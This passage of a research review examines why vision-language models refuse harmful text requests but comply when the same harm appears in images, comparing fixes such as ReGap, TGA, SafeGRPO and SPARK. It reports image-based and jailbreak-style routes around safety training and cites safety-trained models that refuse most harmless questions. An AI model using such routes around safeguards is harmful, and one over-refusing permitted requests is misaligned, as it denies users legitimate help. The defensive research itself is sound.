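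LLaVA's scores on ordinary tasks give some support to the second explanation. Scores were slightly lower with ReGap on eight of ten tests. The largest drop, from 58.2 to 55.6, was on questions that require reading text in images. The ten scores average 47.1 without ReGap and 46.5 with it, although the paper reports averages of 49.6 and 48.5.

Two other results count against the weaker-image explanation. The score on a test designed to require the image rose from 32.6 to 35.2. A model with a much weaker view of the image should also misread harmful requests printed in it and so answer fewer of them, but the unsafe rate on a test of such requests stayed at about 59%. The explanation is more plausible for the combination with SimCLIP. That combination lowered the unsafe rate to 44.0%, although neither method alone had reduced it by more than 2.2 points, and Yang and colleagues report no ordinary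 scores for it.

Three controls would help to separate the possible causes:

- Change only the length. Li and colleagues added a normalisation layer after LLaVA-1.5's adapter to bring image tokens to the length of word embeddings, and the model's scores improved on both image and text tasks. Running ReGap's safety tests on this model would show how much of the benefit comes from shorter tokens.
- Match the overall statistics without matching images to captions. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) sets the adapter's weights from summary statistics of each modality, without captions or training. The resulting models perform nearly as well as ones whose adapters trained on 558,000 captioned images. If they were also as safe as ReGap's, pulling each image towards its own caption would be unnecessary.
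- Weaken the image without closing the gap. Blending every image token with the average image token makes images less distinct but leaves the modality offset unchanged. Researchers could increase the blending until ordinary scores fell as much as they do with ReGap. If the unsafe rate fell by as much too, ReGap's benefit would probably come from a weaker image.

### Aligning hidden states with a caption

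Text-guided alignment (TGA) is meant to bring images and text together inside the language model instead of at its input. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) first asked models to describe both 20,531 disturbing or risky images, such as pictures of guns and gore, and captions of the same images. The table shows how often the models refused, averaged over seven kinds of content.

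| Model | Its language model, captions | Full model, captions | Full model, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 33.8% | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 23.5% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9% | 74.6% | 4.6% |

To find where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token and looked for the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gained more probability than any other word:

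gain of a word at layer j = log(probability at layer j / probability at layer j − 1)

Blocking attention to the harmful words reduced refusals most at the layers this method identified. Adding the caption's average hidden state to the image tokens increased refusals of images most at the same layers. Both results support the idea that those layers can trigger refusal if they receive the right information. As with ShiftDC, though, the caption may also supply content that the model missed in the image.

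TGA therefore trains the model to give an image and its caption similar hidden states. Despite the focus of this analysis, the loss covers every layer:

L_guide = Σⱼ [ −cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ) + log(1 + exp(cos(Rⱼ, Cⱼ) − cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ))) ]

At layer j, Iⱼ is the average hidden state of the image tokens, Cⱼ is the same average for a caption written by another model, and Rⱼ is the average for a related text retrieved from a large collection. The first term rewards similarity between the image and its caption. The second penalises the model if the retrieved text resembles the caption more closely than the image does. If the retrieved text's similarity to the caption is 0.7, raising the image's from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the loss at that layer from 0.30 to −0.16.

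Cosine similarity ignores length, so the model can't reduce this loss just by shrinking its image tokens. The loss compares averages, so individual tokens can still differ. The language model can also adapt, because TGA continues through fine-tuning.

With TGA, a model built on Mistral-7B refused 21.2% of the images on average, about 63% of the rate at which the language model alone refused captions. On ordinary benchmarks, it scored similar to or better than LLaVA-1.5 built on the same language model, such as 34.6 compared with 32.9 on MM-Vet.

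Some of the safety gain may come from the retrieved text, which the model receives during use as well as training. The collection includes 5,000 harmful texts, so a harmful picture can add text to the prompt that signals the harm. Xu and colleagues found that giving LLaVA-1.5 retrieved text didn't make it much safer, and that TGA without retrieval was still safer than LLaVA-1.5, so the training must contribute something. They don't report how often TGA refuses to describe harmless pictures, and it's doubtful that refusing to describe a picture of a cigarette is an improvement.

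### Does visual training erase safety training?

The main rival explanation is that visual fine-tuning makes the language model forget its safety training. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, removed unsafe text and images from LLaVA's training data before using it to train LLaMA-2 Chat 7B. The model's unsafe rate on text-only prompts still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The distance between image and text tokens can't explain this rise, because these prompts contained no images.

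Xu and colleagues found almost no change in text refusals after visual training. Lee and colleagues found that the unsafe rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on one set of harmful requests, and from 10.9% to 58.1% on another set containing prompts designed to get around safety training. Part of the difference may be that visual training weakens a model's resistance to such prompts more than its refusal of obviously harmful requests. InstructBLIP also keeps its language model frozen, so visual training could do little to change its text refusals.

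Forgetting may also explain part of the excess that ReGap did not remove. Yang and colleagues compared LLaVA, when given images, to Vicuna before visual training, so the 38-point difference combines the effect of adding an image with any loss of safety during fine-tuning. Testing the fine-tuned LLaVA without images would separate the two effects.

Lee and colleagues looked for the damage in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusal. After visual training, the hidden states in these layers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to those of the original model. Freezing the layers during training preserved more of the model's safety on text but improved safety on images only modestly. Freezing layers 15 to 31 didn't prevent the decline in safety, even though those layers had changed more.

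Forgetting therefore explains the loss of safety on text better than the failure on images. It also can't explain why LLaVA-1.5 became far less safe in Liu and colleagues' tests when an image accompanied the same harmful requests. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model still had safety training that the image prevented it from applying.

Two other methods support the same conclusion. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) adds learned vectors to a model's input and finds that they extend its text safety to images. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) strengthens signs of risk in selected image tokens of models such as Qwen2-VL, without any training, and greatly reduces successful attacks. The paper concludes that the language model retains its knowledge of safety, but that signs of risk in the image weaken through the model's layers.

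How much fine-tuning weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests may depend on the model's design. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless text preserved the refusal signal in the late layers of AF3, a model with a frozen audio encoder and an adapter. In Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuning on harmless text weakened that signal more than fine-tuning on harmless audio did.

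### Safety training with images

Training a model on harmful images and suitable refusals usually reduces its unsafe rate far more than ReGap does, but can make the model refuse too much. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways, by mixing safety examples into the visual training and by adding them afterwards. The last column of the table gives refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

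| LLaMA-2 Chat 7B | Unsafe rate, text | Unsafe rate, images | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before visual training | 10.4% | – | 68.0% |
| After visual training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Safety examples added afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |

These unsafe rates aren't comparable with ReGap's, because the two studies used different judges. Within this study, the mixed version became much safer with images but remained unsafe with text, where it didn't regain the safety the model had lost. Some of the original model's safety came from general caution, since it refused 68% of the harmless questions.

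Adding the safety examples afterwards worked for both formats, but the model's score on one test of visual ability fell from 61.2 to 2.0. Lee and colleagues reduced this loss by averaging the model's weights with those of a more capable but less safe version, in a ratio of 4 to 6. The merged model was about as safe as the safety-trained model and kept most of the more capable version's visual ability.

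Over-refusal remains a problem in newer models. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard, the image safety dataset that Lee and colleagues used. They kept the image encoder and adapter frozen. The model's safety score on harmful requests in images rose from 84.4 to 97.3 out of 100, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 21% to 95%. Its average score on ordinary tasks fell from 78.0 to 16.9, partly because it stopped giving answers in the required format.

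SafeGRPO uses reinforcement learning instead. The model describes the image, judges whether the image, the text and their combination are safe, and then answers or refuses. Training rewards both correct judgements and a suitable response:

reward = format × (0.5 × judgement score + 0.5 × response score)

The format term is 1 if the model follows the required structure and 0 otherwise. With this training, the safety score reached 99.6, refusals of harmless requests stayed at about 20%, and ordinary scores rose slightly. The model describes the picture in text before it decides, so the method may partly avoid the gap instead of closing it.

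### Evidence from later models

No study appears to have repeated ReGap or TGA on a current open model. Later work has mostly changed how the language model uses images instead of retraining the adapter. *SPARK* (Azfar and Khan, 2026) edits the keys and values that a model stores for attention. It first trains a temporary add-on that makes the model less safe, records how the add-on changes the keys and values on the same inputs, and then discards it. At run time, SPARK removes the directions of those changes and restores some of the useful information that the removal would otherwise erase. It reduced the unsafe rate of LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 39.2% to 12.4% on a test where the harmful content is in the image, while accuracy on MMMU fell from 48.4% to 47.8%.

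The most recent evidence shows that a model can refuse or comply with the same harmful request about an image depending on the kind of answer it has to give. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of requests, with the same image and question within each pair. One version asked for an answer in words, and the other for a point or box marking a location, which a robot or computer-use agent could act on. When the requests had clear harmful intent, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of those asking for words and 9.7% of those asking for a location. Both versions used the same image, so its distance from text at the adapter's output can't explain the difference.

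Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned the language model, leaving the image encoder and adapter frozen. They used at most 300 harmful examples paired with refusals, along with ordinary location tasks and harmless requests. Refusal rates rose to 92.9% for answers in words and 96.5% for locations. On robot-safety requests, which were absent from the training data, refusal rates rose from 45.7% to 79.9% for words and from 4.9% to 68.9% for locations. The model located ordinary objects as accurately as before, but its refusal rate on a separate test of harmless requests rose from 15.3% to 24.7%.

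When the safety data contained only answers in words, refusal rates for harmful location requests fell to between 0% and 3%, below the original model's rates. Training on refusals of location requests improved refusals of both those requests and requests answered in words.

The researchers also calculated a refusal direction from harmful and harmless typed prompts. After fine-tuning, the hidden states of harmful requests about images lay further along this direction, especially when the request asked for a location. The hidden states of harmless requests stayed near those of the harmless typed prompts. The model became safer even though the adapter still gave the language model the same image tokens.
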